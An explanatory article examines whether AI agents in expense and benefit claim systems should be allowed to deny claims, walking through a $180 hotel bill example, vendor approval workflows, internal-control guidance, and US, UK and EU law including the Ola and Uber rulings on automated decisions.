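# Whether AI agents should be allowed to deny people's claims, and who should hold that authority

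## What does it mean for an AI agent to deny a claim?

A claim is a person's request for money or cover that they say a rule, contract or law entitles them to. The person is the claimant, and the payer is the employer, insurer or public body that would have to pay. A denial is a decision not to pay all or part of the claim. Payers have used computers on claims for decades, mostly for arithmetic and simple checks. They now also use AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that reads a claim, applies a policy to it and can act on the result. Many of these systems are allowed to approve a claim alone but must send every possible denial to a person, a design called approve-only automation.

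Workers make many kinds of claims. The most ordinary is the expense claim, where an employee pays for a train or a hotel on the employer's behalf and asks for the money back. Workers also claim unpaid wages, overtime, bonuses, and pay during sickness or parental leave, usually from their employer. An injured worker claims compensation from the employer's insurer or, in some places, a public fund. Someone who has lost a job claims unemployment benefit from a public agency. In the United States, many people also get health cover through an employer, so a dispute over a scan or an operation may be a claim against the employer's own plan or an insurer. The insurer often decides before the treatment whether it will pay, which is called prior authorization.

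A denial can be partial. *Claims procedure*, a US regulation on employer benefit plans in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines an "adverse benefit determination" to include reducing or ending a benefit as well as failing to pay "in whole or in part". The regulation applies to plans such as health and disability cover, not to hotel bills, but its definition is useful here because many problems with claims are never labelled "denied".

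The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them partly on their own, using tools when a goal requires it. It keeps "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. Software that checks one claim against one policy fits the narrower term, "AI agent". For claims, the important part of the definition is acting, because a program that only highlights a line on a receipt does not change who decides.

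### A hotel bill for $180

Suppose an engineer stays one night in a hotel to see a client, pays the $180 bill with her own card and claims it back from her employer. The bill is $140 for the room and $40 for a late checkout, which she bought because the client had moved the meeting to the afternoon and she needed somewhere to work until then. Her employer's travel policy covers the room rate and taxes but excludes "optional extras". Two sensible managers could disagree about whether the late checkout was optional.

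She may submit the claim just by forwarding the hotel's email. Software then reads the receipt. Oracle's *Overview of Expenses Agent* describes a system that extracts the merchant, date and amount and creates an expense item from them. Mistakes can happen even at this stage. If the room cost $140 but the software records the full $180 bill as the room charge, the room will appear to exceed a cap of $150 a night.

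The agent next checks the expense against the employer's written policy. Ramp, which sells expense software, explains in its *Policy Agent Overview* that its agent compares the relevant passage with the receipt, the employee's stated business purpose, the trip details and other context. The agent then recommends approving the expense, denying it, or sending it to a person for review. It recommends review only when it is uncertain, context is missing or the policy requires a human reviewer, so the late checkout should go to a person.

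A person or a system then decides the claim. Suppose the engineer's manager approves the room and denies the late checkout. The payroll system transfers $140. A notice should follow, and its contents vary greatly by type of claim. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a benefit plan must give the specific reasons for a denial, the plan provision behind it, any further material needed to complete the claim, and the procedure for having the denial reviewed. The engineer may get one line in an app. With Ramp's product, she could not see the agent's assessment, so her explanation would depend on what the reviewer chose to write. The last stage is the appeal, a request for someone inside or outside the organisation to review the denial. For her, that probably means emailing the finance department.

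An agent could act at every one of these stages, including the appeal, and a payer can choose how much to automate each one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. An employer might therefore let software handle all the receipts and still leave every decision to managers. The scheme is a little too coarse for claims, though, because recommending a denial and deciding on one would both fall under "selecting a decision", as lower and higher degrees of automation.

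### Recommending, deciding and carrying out

Three powers involved in denying a claim need separate names. Recommending a denial means proposing that the payer should not pay. Deciding it means making that proposal the payer's answer. Carrying it out means putting the answer into effect by withholding the money, stopping a benefit or sending the notice.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) drew a similar line inside companies, splitting a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial effects of their own decisions survive partly by giving ratification and monitoring to different people from those who initiate and implement. In this scheme, the recommendation about the $40 is initiation and the manager's answer is ratification. But Fama and Jensen were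 concerned with protecting owners from managers who spend the owners' money. Here the engineer bears the loss from a bad denial, and everyone in the chain works for the party that saves $40, so splitting the powers does not by itself protect her. The eCFR regulation addresses part of this problem by barring disability plans from hiring, paying or promoting the people who judge claims according to how likely they are to support denials.

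It is not always obvious whether a person or an agent has decided to deny a claim. If an agent's recommendation to deny takes effect after 48 hours unless a manager objects, then in most cases the agent has decided, even though the manager's name may be on the record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the human user, and two of those roles are relevant here. The agent turns to an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. An "observer" can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver level. When a person signs off without examining the case, which is known as nominal review or rubber-stamping, the software holds the deciding power in practice.

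Some products don't let the agent decide at all. ApprovalMax, whose software routes supplier bills for approval, has built an agent that compares each bill with the supplier's history but cannot approve, deny or change the bill. According to The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*, the company's finance chief, Dan Schonfeld, argues that the person who approved a wrong payment remains accountable for it and that no one can automate that responsibility. The design shows that an agent can be useful when it only informs the person who decides, although supplier bills are not employees' claims.

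Carrying out a denial is clerical work for a hotel bill, but for a patient halfway through a course of treatment, the timing matters more than almost anything else. If a US employer health plan has approved such a course and then decides to cut it short, the eCFR regulation requires the plan to give notice early enough for the patient to appeal and get an answer before the cut takes effect. An agent that made the decision and carried it out immediately would leave no time for the appeal.

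### Rules, scores and language models

Older kinds of software are also used to deny claims, and they fail in different ways. A fixed rule compares a value with a limit, such as $150 a night for a hotel. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can see the rule can work out why a claim was denied. Ramp also has such rules, which it calls "flags". In *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, it advises employers to keep a few flags for matters like duplicate receipts and to move most of the policy into written text for the agent.

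A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past claims. It might give the hotel bill a 12% chance of being fraudulent, and the payer chooses how high the score must be before someone investigates. Such a score can be useful for ranking bills by risk of fraud, but it doesn't help determine whether a late checkout was optional.

A language-model agent works from the text of the policy, the receipt and the engineer's note about the moved meeting. It can produce a conclusion, cite a passage in support, and use other software to act on that conclusion. It may also misread the policy or treat two nearly identical claims differently, and its conclusion may be wrong even when the written reason is fluent.

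### How a claim fails without a denial

A payer can avoid paying a claim without deciding against the claimant, for example by sending the claim back. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses private contractors to process claims. One contractor, Noridian, returns a claim as "unprocessable" if it has missing or invalid information, even just an expired number. Noridian's *Incomplete or Invalid Claims Processing Terminology* states that such a claim "is not denied, and, as such, is not afforded appeal rights". Another contractor, CGS Medicare, makes the same distinction in its *Claim status and corrections*. The sender can correct or resubmit a returned claim, while a medical denial allows a formal request for a new decision.

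Returning a claim for correction is often the right thing to do, because nobody can judge a bill with no date on it and a correction is quicker than an appeal. But some claimants cannot supply what the system requires. If the engineer's hotel will not issue an itemised receipt and the software accepts nothing else, her $180 claim can be returned repeatedly for months without a denial she can contest. According to the Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation* guidance, when someone incorrectly files a request for approval of a treatment, a US employer health plan must explain the proper procedure within five days, or 24 hours if the case is urgent. This duty applies only if the request reached the people who normally handle benefits and named the patient, the condition and the treatment.

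A payer can also hold a claim without deciding it. The eCFR regulation gives plans 72 hours to decide urgent medical claims and 45 days to decide disability claims, with up to two extensions of 30 days each. If a plan extends the deadline on a disability claim because the claimant has not sent information, the time spent waiting for the claimant's response does not count toward the deadline. Requesting more documents therefore gives the plan more time, even if it did not need them.

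A payer may also not answer at all. In a court opinion on FindLaw, a letter told a man named McQuillin that his insurer, Hartford, had 45 days from his appeal to give a "final decision" on his disability claim, unless it extended the period in writing beforehand. He appealed on April 11, 2020, so without an extension the answer was due by May 26. The deadline matters because when a plan fails to follow the required procedure, the regulation generally lets the claimant treat the internal process as finished and go to court, though it sets no such deadline for the engineer's hotel bill.

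A denial is easier to miss when part of the claim is paid. If an employee claims $180 and receives the message "Approved: $140," the other $40 has been denied. A claimant may also give up part of a claim before anyone rules on it. Oracle's agent, according to *What does Expenses Agent mean in practice for employees?*, asks employees for missing or out-of-policy details and then submits their expenses on a schedule. An employee asked about a $40 late checkout charge may decide it isn't worth the trouble and delete the line.

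Under approve-only automation, an agent cannot formally deny a claim, but it may still be able to return it, leave it in a queue or ask for one more document. An employer that counts only formal denials would miss these actions.

### Wrongful denial and wrongful approval

A wrongful denial is a denial of a claim that the payer should have paid. Suppose the travel policy has a clause that allows extras when a client's schedule makes them necessary, and both the agent and the manager missed it. The engineer loses $40 unless she notices, appeals and wins. With health cover, the harm can be much worse than losing the disputed sum, because a patient may go without treatment, and a later payment does not undo that.

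A wrongful approval occurs when a payer pays a claim it should have denied. If the meeting had never moved and the engineer wanted the room for a nap, the employer loses the $40. An insurer may pass such losses on through premiums, and taxpayers bear a public body's losses. Payers therefore have good reason to check claims. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts for expense fraud, which people used to do with templates from dubious websites.

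Both definitions depend on what the payer "should" have done, and the employer's policy alone does not settle that. A contract or statute may entitle the worker to more than the policy allows. The policy may also be badly written. *Update your policy on the fly during expense review* explains that a Ramp reviewer who overrules the agent can record that the "Policy is wrong". So an agent can follow its instructions correctly and still wrongly deny a claim. Those instructions may also differ from what the claimant has read, since the policy text that Ramp's agent uses is separate from the employee handbook and can contain hidden notes.

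### The power in dispute

The hard question is whether an agent's conclusion that the $40 breaks the policy may become the employer's answer when no person has examined the claim. European data protection law calls this a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement. A denial that a person reviewed only nominally would still fall into that category.

If software may not have the power to deny claims, someone else must, and the candidates have different interests and knowledge. The engineer's manager knows about the moved meeting but also has a budget to keep. The finance department knows the policy but has never met the client. A reviewer from outside the organisation has no stake in the $40 claim but would cost more than that to consult. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects agentic AI to bring more automated decision-making and says organisations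 remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy. That position doesn't settle which person at the employer, if any, has to look at the hotel bill before the claim is denied.

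## How do employers divide the decision between agents and people?

Many expense products support approve-only automation. Employers set it up in an approval workflow, the series of steps a claim passes through before payment. A few settings in that workflow determine whether a person looks at the engineer's $40 late checkout.

### Ramp's agent, step by step

The employer first has to give the agent a policy. With Ramp's Policy Agent, an administrator can start from a template, the existing employee handbook or another document, and the software converts it into structured text. According to Ramp, the conversion removes filler and does not invent rules, though it can add rules that are in the employer's travel settings but not in the uploaded document. The agent cannot interpret images or links, so if the handbook gives its hotel limits in a picture of a table, someone has to type them out.

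Once the engineer submits her bill, the agent can consider her department, role, office and recent expenses, as well as the receipt and trip details. An employer can therefore write a rule that covers late checkouts for sales staff but not for engineers, and the agent can apply it without asking her anything.

The agent then labels the expense "Approval recommended", "Requires review" or "Rejection recommended", using the last label only for clear violations. The late checkout should get "Requires review", but if the policy explicitly excluded late checkouts, the agent should recommend rejecting the same $40. The agent includes the policy passage that supports its recommendation. Ramp's homepage also groups claims under headings such as "Reimbursements ready to reject", which suggests fairly strongly to reviewers that they should reject those claims.

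An agent's recommendation is only advice unless the employer lets it take effect. Ramp explains in its approval instructions that an administrator can place the agent before the managers, between two approvers or at the end of the chain. The administrator can also let it approve expenses alone under set conditions, such as an amount below $1,000, a particular department or a low-risk merchant. Claims that don't meet the conditions continue through the workflow or go straight to a person. Automatic approval may already be on for new customers who keep the default workflows, so an agent could be approving claims without the employer having thought much about it.

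Ramp's guides describe a common configuration in which the agent approves expenses automatically but a person reviews every rejection it recommends. Administrators can choose this configuration, but Ramp does not require it. Reviewers have the final say and can approve an expense against the agent's recommendation, reject one that it approved, or ask the employee for changes or repayment. A log records the recommendation, the policy version and any override.

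Employers cannot test the agent on invented claims, because it runs only on live ones. Ramp advises them to show approval recommendations only to administrators and owners at first, and to check that test claims still go to a person. Hiding the recommendations does not by itself stop the agent from approving claims.

### Products that require a person

In its *Admin guide* for agents that act as approvers, the payments company Airwallex requires every approval rule to name a person to handle exceptions. The agent approves expenses it has verified. If it finds a problem, cannot handle that type of spending or times out, the claim goes to the named person. Any approver or administrator can also overturn the agent's approval. After that, the agent can't approve the expense again, even if the employee resubmits it with better evidence.

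Airwallex's guide explains that compliant expenses go through without waiting for a human review, so its statement that the agent "can never be the sole decision-maker" is true of denials but not of approvals.

OFX, another payments company, gives its software less power. OFX's *What is the Policy Enforcer and how does it work?* (2026) says that the software suggests whether to approve, reject or investigate an expense, but the human reviewer is ultimately responsible for judging whether the expense is reasonable and within policy. The engineer's manager would still have to review every claim, including the many that nobody would question.

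Sage, an accounting software company, lets employers set an amount below which its software can approve whole expense reports. In *Automatic approvals on Sage Expense Management*, Sage tells employers to write rules that catch exceptional expenses, and any report containing one goes to a person. A report that qualifies skips its assigned approver, and the employee gets an email about the approval, according to the *Sage Expense Management* release notes.

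Missing information can also lead to very different results. According to Airwallex's *Admin guide* to the policy agent, the agent never counts a blank field against an employee if the employer has hidden that field on the expense form. If the agent needs the field to apply a spending limit and cannot infer its value from the receipt or notes, it passes the expense.

### Software that can reject a claim

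Some products give agents more authority. Expensify's *AI Agent Capabilities* includes sample instructions for rejecting a whole expense report, or for rejecting single expenses and letting the rest through, with a reason for the employee. An agent with administrator rights can also take over a report that the workflow sent to someone else. One sample instruction is "Seize reports with violations and reject them". An agent following it might reject the late checkout before a manager who would have approved it can review the report.

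In Expensify, a rejected report goes back to the employee with a comment, so many rejections are closer to returned claims than to final denials. But that helps only if the employee can fix the problem. Expensify's *Use Suggested Agent Rules* offers ready-made rules that an administrator can adopt or edit. The default wording of one rejects any single expense of $75 or more, and an employee can't lower the price of a hotel after the stay. Other rules reject handwritten receipts, receipts that are not in English and anything dated on a weekend. Someone returning from a trade fair in Osaka could have receipts that break all three.

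The agent can also end a claim without rejecting it. Expensify's sample instructions include marking expenses over $500 as non-reimbursable and deleting expenses that have no receipt.

Expensify's documentation is a little inconsistent about whether RuleBot, the agent that enforces these rules, can reject claims. *Automate Workflows with Agent Rules* lists its actions as asking questions, editing, forwarding and approving, yet most of the suggested rules that RuleBot enforces call for rejection. Expensify warns administrators that a language model evaluates the rules and can make mistakes. AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software, explicitly lists "auto-rejecting the expense" among its agents' actions.

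Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a feature that lets customers build a chain of AI stages and human stages. Each AI stage approves or rejects the request. By default, an approval sends the request to the next stage and a rejection ends it. Microsoft has released the feature for early feedback and does not intend it for production use.

In Microsoft's worked example, an AI stage screens each expense. If it approves an expense of $5,000 or less, the employer pays without further review. Larger expenses that it approves go to a manager, then to a second AI stage that checks the budget, and then to finance. The second AI stage can reject an expense that the manager has approved. No person would see the engineer's $180 bill, whether the AI approved or rejected it. People check some of the AI's approvals and none of its rejections, which is the reverse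 of approve-only automation.

Administrators can change the routing, and Microsoft recommends a human stage for sensitive matters such as financial transactions and personnel actions. However, Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* lists expense claims and requests for time off among the intended uses, and insurance claims among the decisions that the system was not built for. Microsoft also acknowledges in the FAQ that the AI cannot ask clarifying questions, so it could not ask the engineer about her moved meeting. Yet Microsoft's advice on writing instructions suggests telling the AI to reject an expense if its category is missing. Airwallex's agent would not count a missing category against the employee if the employer had hidden the field or made it optional.

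The vendor or the employer chooses whether to limit an agent to approving claims, and an administrator can sometimes remove that limit by editing a line of instructions.

### What the employee can see

In Ramp's product, no setting lets the engineer see the agent's assessment, because the visibility control covers only reviewers, administrators and owners. Ramp states that employees get no notice when an administrator edits the agent's version of the policy, and that no one has to sign the handbook again after such an edit.

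This makes the rules hard to follow even for someone who tries. Suppose that in March the finance department adds a line to the agent's version saying that late checkouts are optional extras. In April the engineer texts Ramp's policy assistant to ask whether she can claim one. The assistant answers from the employee handbook, which still mentions only "optional extras", and she reasonably concludes that a late checkout for work is fine. The agent then recommends rejecting her claim under a rule she could not have read. If she appeals, she will probably argue about the handbook while the reviewer looks at a different text.

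Some employers want to keep certain rules out of the policy employees see. In Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, Meng Murphy, who runs accounting at the software company Glia, explains that Glia pays for mobile phones only for certain people and teams, and that she did not want this in the visible policy. Hidden notes let the agent apply the restriction anyway. They can also work in an employee's favour. Airwallex's example is a note that lifts a $50 dinner limit for the sales team during a busy week.

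Employers have a good reason to keep some checks secret. Business Travel News describes an employee who repeatedly claims cash dinners at $1 below the amount that requires a receipt, a pattern that software can detect more easily than a person reading one report. Publishing the details of such a check would help people evade it. But a rule about who may claim for a phone decides what an employee is owed, and if that rule is secret, honest employees can break it without knowing.

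Other products give employees more information. Airwallex shows the agent's flags to all users by default, with links to the relevant parts of the policy, though an employer can limit the flags to administrators and owners. A flag based on a hidden note reads only "admin restriction", so the employee learns that a hidden rule exists but not how to meet it. When a transaction breaks a rule, U.S. Bank's Spend Management platform sends the cardholder an alert with steps to fix it (*What are expense policies in the Spend Management platform?*). SAP offers an agent that checks a report for receipt problems before the employee submits it.

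### How many employers use AI checks

Fewer than 30% of the corporate travel buyers in Business Travel News's 2026 research said they used AI tools to audit expenses and detect fraud. Those who did rated the tools 4.07 out of 5 for effectiveness, the highest score of any category in the survey. The question covered AI auditing in general, so the share of employers whose agents approve claims on their own is presumably smaller.

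Large employers have the most obvious reason to adopt these tools. Paula Prejs, who manages travel and expenses at the lighting manufacturer Signify, told Business Travel News that her team at a smaller company used to audit every expense report by hand. She did not think a team could do that at Signify, even if it had no other work. Signify uses an SAP Concur tool in about 60 countries, and Prejs said about 10% to 15% of its reports need a manual audit.

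The automated audit at the chemical manufacturer IFF rejected all minibar expenses, and it flagged an employee who had bought a bottle of water. IFF then changed the rule to reject only minibar expenses above a certain cost. The software had applied the original rule correctly, but the rule was too broad, presumably because its author wasn't thinking of water. The new rule is better but still crude, since it may allow a cheap beer and reject an expensive bottle of water. Changing the rule also helps only future travellers unless someone reviews the earlier claims.

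Adriana Menéndez-Huerta, IFF's global travel and expense manager, said the automation had saved the equivalent of at least three full-time employees. She also said employers should expect friction with employees when the system rejects expense reports that might have gone through before. Some of those rejections will be correct, because the old checks were lax. An employer can't tell from a rise in rejections whether its new system is more accurate.

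Vendors' figures about their own products need similar caution. Navan reports that 73% of the expenses it processes go through without human intervention. Ramp claims that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% with accuracy above 99%, and elsewhere that its agent catches seven times as much out-of-policy spending. Airwallex puts its agent's agreement with human reviewers at 99.4%, but the agent and the reviewers could agree and both be wrong, particularly if reviewers accept recommendations without examining the claims.

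High overall agreement can also hide a poor record on denials, because most expense claims are unremarkable. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims, flags 20 of them as violations and agrees with reviewers on 99.4% of the total. That leaves six disagreements. If all six were among the flagged claims, reviewers would consider 30% of the flags wrong. An employer deciding whether to let an agent reject claims needs the error rate among proposed rejections, which none of these figures provides.

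### Fake receipts

AI image generators give employers a reason for stricter checks. Business Travel News notes that these tools can produce receipts with realistic logos that a human auditor will struggle to identify as fake. It also quotes Christopher Juneau, an SAP Concur executive, who wrote that the company's Verify tool flags about 1% of the receipts it reviews as potentially AI-generated. This is the company's own figure, and it counts receipts that are suspected but not proven to be fake. Juneau thought AI was changing how people commit expense fraud but not making it more frequent.

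Detectors can miss fake receipts and flag real ones. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*, Ramp's detector checks an image's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file, for markers of AI systems. But image generators can fake metadata. Expensify's suggested rule instead rejects receipts with garbled item names, a fabricated layout or totals that do not add up. A careful forger can avoid all of these flaws, and the rule may reject a real receipt from a small restaurant with a bad printer.

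A mistake here also harms the employee beyond the price of dinner, because telling her that her receipt looks fake amounts to accusing her of fraud. These flags are a good reason to send a claim to a person but a weak reason to let software reject it, even if the employer is comfortable with automatically rejecting, say, duplicate receipts.

### Separating the duties

Accountants have long divided authority over payments among people, under a principle called segregation of duties, so that no one person controls a payment from start to finish. An employee claims $180, a manager approves the claim, and someone else sends the money. If one person did all three, they could invent a hotel stay and collect the money for it.

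Employers also limit how much each person may approve. A team leader might have authority up to $1,000 and a director up to $10,000, with anything larger going to the head of finance. An agent that can approve expenses under $1,000 has roughly the team leader's authority. But these limits exist to control spending, so they do little to restrict who can deny a claim. In Microsoft's example, the $5,000 limit applies only after the AI has approved an expense, and the AI could reject a $50,000 claim without anyone else's consent.

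The main current guidance on internal control comes from COSO, a US committee whose five sponsors include the professional bodies for accountants and internal auditors. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) does not rule out software as an approver. One of its examples is an agent that matches accounting records and posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a sample check afterwards. Under the same rule, no single administrator could raise an expense agent's limit from $1,000 to $2,000.

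COSO also recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its outputs. Expensify's design does not fit this advice well, because RuleBot joins the employer's account as an administrator, the role people need to write its rules, and the employer can also make it an approver. A small firm with one finance manager can have the same problem whatever software it uses, since that manager may write the policy, set up the agent and review what it flags.

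COSO says each AI tool should have a named owner who can change it and is accountable for its results, and that human checking should increase with the risk. It suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision where the business, legal or regulatory impact is significant. COSO does not set an amount at which an expense claim becomes significant, and a $40 claim may matter little to the employer but a good deal to a junior employee who has already paid the money.

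COSO's guidance was written for financial reporting, but one of its distinctions also applies well to claims. It says that management relies on an AI system if a person approves the system's work using only its output. If the person repeats the check on some or all of the items, the AI has only assisted. A manager who rejects the late checkout after reading only the agent's summary, without opening the receipt or reading the engineer's note, is relying on the agent. COSO expects stronger evidence that the system works when management relies on it, including records of its configuration and model version.

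COSO's example of an expense-monitoring model includes two measures of error. Recall is the share of real violations that the model catches. Precision, the share of flagged expenses that really are violations, is the measure that protects claimants. If either falls below a set level in a month, the model needs retraining, and people must test the new version against the old one before it goes live. COSO's longer case studies concern a missed contract clause, a missed accounting entry and a leak of company plans, all of which harm the organisation. An employer could use the same controls to look for wrongful denials, but it would have to choose to use them that way.

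Many organisations have not yet settled how to divide the decision. Only 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous AI agents, according to figures cited by Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject.

The table sets out a typical division of tasks in a firm with approve-only automation, pieced together from the vendors' guides and COSO's recommendations.

| Task | Usual holder | The agent's part | Weak point for the claimant |
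|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Finance department, often with human resources | Converts the text and may suggest edits | The agent's version can differ from the handbook |
| Configure the agent | Controller or finance administrator | None | One person may be able to change a limit or add a hidden rule |
| Approve | The agent for clear, low-value claims; otherwise a manager | Approves within set limits | A reviewer can later reverse the approval and ask for repayment |
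| Deny | Manager or finance reviewer | Recommends a denial and cites the policy | The reviewer may read only the recommendation |
| Audit | Finance team or internal auditors | Flags unusual claims and patterns | Auditors may check payments and ignore denials |
| Hear appeals | Usually the same manager or finance team | May reassess the claim if the employee adds information | Nobody new looks at the claim |

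The arrangements for appeals are the least developed. Ramp's reviewers can overrule the agent and rate its assessments, while the employee can add a receipt or a better explanation, which may lead the agent to assess the expense again. That is enough if a document was missing, but it doesn't help much if the engineer thinks the rule itself is wrong or that the manager misread it. People disagree about who should hear such complaints, but the usual arrangement is clearly flawed because the controller who wrote "optional extras" may also have configured the agent, and may be the person who answers the engineer's email.

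## What must an employer do in law before its system refuses to pay?

A statute or the employment contract may require an employer to pay a claim even when its software has correctly found a breach of the expense policy. Other laws govern how the employer decides, including whether a person must take part. Legislators mostly wrote those laws with dismissals, suspended accounts and credit scores in mind, so it is often unclear whether they apply to a claim for a $40 late checkout fee.

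### Does the employer owe the money?

California has one of the stricter laws on expenses. Section 2802 of its Labor Code, which appears in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), requires an employer to reimburse "all necessary expenditures or losses" that employees incur as a direct consequence of their duties. A company policy cannot narrow that test of necessity. Suppose the engineer works in Sacramento and her employer's policy explicitly excludes late checkouts. An agent that recommended a denial would be applying the policy correctly, but the employer might still owe her the $40, because the client moved the meeting and she needed somewhere to work. The employer could reply that the client's lobby would have been adequate. The dispute would then be about whether she needed the room, which is irrelevant under the policy.

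If she wins, she is owed interest from the day she paid the hotel and can recover the reasonable cost of enforcing her right, including attorney's fees. An employer that fights over $40 and loses could therefore pay thousands. The state's Labor Commissioner can also issue a citation.

Richard Stuart, a former employee of the electronics retailer RadioShack, brought a class action over unreimbursed work expenses. According to an order on Justia, the court held that an employer's duty to reimburse begins once it knows, or has reason to know, of the expense. The court rejected Stuart's view that the duty begins when the employee spends the money, and RadioShack's view that it begins only when the employee asks for it. RadioShack also argued that employees who didn't follow its internal deadlines and procedures had waived their right to the money. The court rejected this because employees cannot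 waive the right, HR Daily Advisor reports.

In *Stuart v. Radioshack Corporation* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of California added that the employer must then take every practicable step to pay. Repeated reminders to file expense reports were not enough, because RadioShack could identify the employees and calculate what it owed them from documents it already had.

The judge was not considering AI agents, but his reasoning makes some settings in expense products harder to defend. Once an agent has read a hotel bill, the employer has a record of who paid and how much. If the agent then deletes the expense, or returns the claim a fourth time because a field is blank, the employer will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know about the expense. An employer may still ask for proof that an expense was real, but a missing receipt does not cancel the debt, especially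 if the employer can check the amount against the hotel booking.

The law firm Hopkins & Carley advises employers to reimburse a valid business expense even when the employee broke the expense policy, and to treat the breach as a disciplinary matter. An agent that can only approve or reject claims cannot follow this advice, because it would have to pay the claim and report the breach separately.

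California is less strict about timing. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, notes that the rules on when to pay wages do not apply to expenses, which an employer can reimburse on any reasonable schedule. A claim can therefore wait for some time before the delay breaks the law. Many other US states have no comparable statute, so an employee there usually depends on her contract or the employer's policy.

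In the UK, pay has more protection than expenses. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer may make a deduction from wages only if a statute or the contract authorises it or the worker agreed to it in writing beforehand. Paying less than the full wages due normally counts as a deduction, unless the shortfall comes from an error in calculating gross pay. If payroll software withholds £200 of a salesman's commission because it scores one of his deals as suspicious, the score does not authorise the deduction, so the employer needs a contract term that does.

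The Act's definition of wages includes bonuses, commission, holiday pay and statutory sick pay, but excludes payments for expenses that a worker incurs in doing the job. If the engineer worked in London, she could not challenge the missing $40 for a late checkout as an unlawful deduction. She would have to sue for breach of contract, normally in the civil courts if she still had the job, and few people would do that over $40.

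Employers and workers can disagree about whether a payment is pay or expenses. Thompsons Solicitors describe a case in which the company Mears stopped paying electricians an old allowance and argued that it was an expense. The tribunal decided that the allowance had become a fixed daily payment for work, so the rules on deductions applied.

Those rules also do little to help employees when an agent approves too much. An employer that overpays expenses can deduct the excess from later wages without meeting the usual conditions. So if a reviewer decides in May that the agent should not have approved the late checkout in April, the employer may take the $40 out of the engineer's next pay, and she would have to argue that it was never an overpayment.

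### When European law requires a person

Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them.

If a manager really considers the late checkout and then denies it, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is not "based solely on automated processing". If the manager's review is only nominal, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, still counts the decision as fully automated.

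It is less clear that losing $40 is significant enough. The engineer could argue that a denial has a legal effect, however small the sum, because it takes away something her contract entitles her to. Her employer could answer that Article 22 is meant for matters like credit and jobs. Denying sick pay is more clearly significant, since an employee may need the money for rent.

Under Article 22's exceptions, an organisation can let software decide alone if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law authorises it. Consent is a weak basis for an employer, because employees often cannot safely refuse. An employer would more likely argue that it needs software to perform the employment contract because nobody can check thousands of receipts by hand.

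That is a reasonable argument for automatic approvals but a weaker one for automatic denials. Many expense products can already approve claims automatically while leaving denials to a person, which suggests that automatic denial is convenient rather than necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions under the contract exception even when a person could have made them. This would remove much of the difficulty for employers.

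Even under these exceptions, the employer must provide safeguards. Where it relies on consent or the contract, it must let the employee obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. She can ask a person to reconsider only after the software has denied her claim. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A stricter rule applies to sick pay claims because they usually contain health data. Software cannot decide them alone unless the employee explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

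### Ola's automatic penalties

The best-known cases on Article 22 and pay come from ride-hailing. Ola used software that checked drivers' rides and automatically fined the driver for any ride it classified as invalid.

A group of UK drivers and one Portuguese driver took Ola and Uber to the District Court in Amsterdam. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action. They won a landmark case in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, a few weeks before the Amsterdam court ruled. The drivers wanted their data partly to prove that they were employees, since the degree of control an app has over its drivers is evidence of employment. To also get an explanation of the software, they had to show that it made the kind of decisions Article 22 covers.

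On March 11, 2021, the court ruled that the penalties were such decisions. According to Gellert and colleagues, it found the penalties significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind the penalties and the role of each, so that the drivers could understand the decisions and check whether they were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed no court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation before.

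This reasoning could help the engineer. The court relied on the drivers' contractual rights rather than the size of the penalties, and her claim for the $40 may also rest on a contract. But another court might consider a penalty more serious than a refusal to reimburse a disputed expense, because a penalty takes away money that a driver has earned.

The drivers lost on several other points. The court was not persuaded that Ola's earning profiles, its detection of irregularities or its allocation of rides had a significant enough effect. It also found the request for all personal data too general, although Eurofound (2021) notes that Ola still had to give access to the information behind its earning profiles and fraud scores. On penalties, the drivers won an explanation, but not a refund or a rule that a person must approve each penalty. Gellert and colleagues thought Ola would probably have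 to let drivers ask for human intervention, because Article 22 requires this even when an exception applies.

Uber did better in a related case about drivers whose accounts it had deactivated. Its software looked for signs of fraud, but according to WageIndicator's March 2021 case summary, Uber deactivated a driver only after two employees on its risk team agreed. The court concluded that the deactivations were not fully automated. However, the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team's work, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The ruling therefore gave little guidance on how thorough the employees' review had to be.

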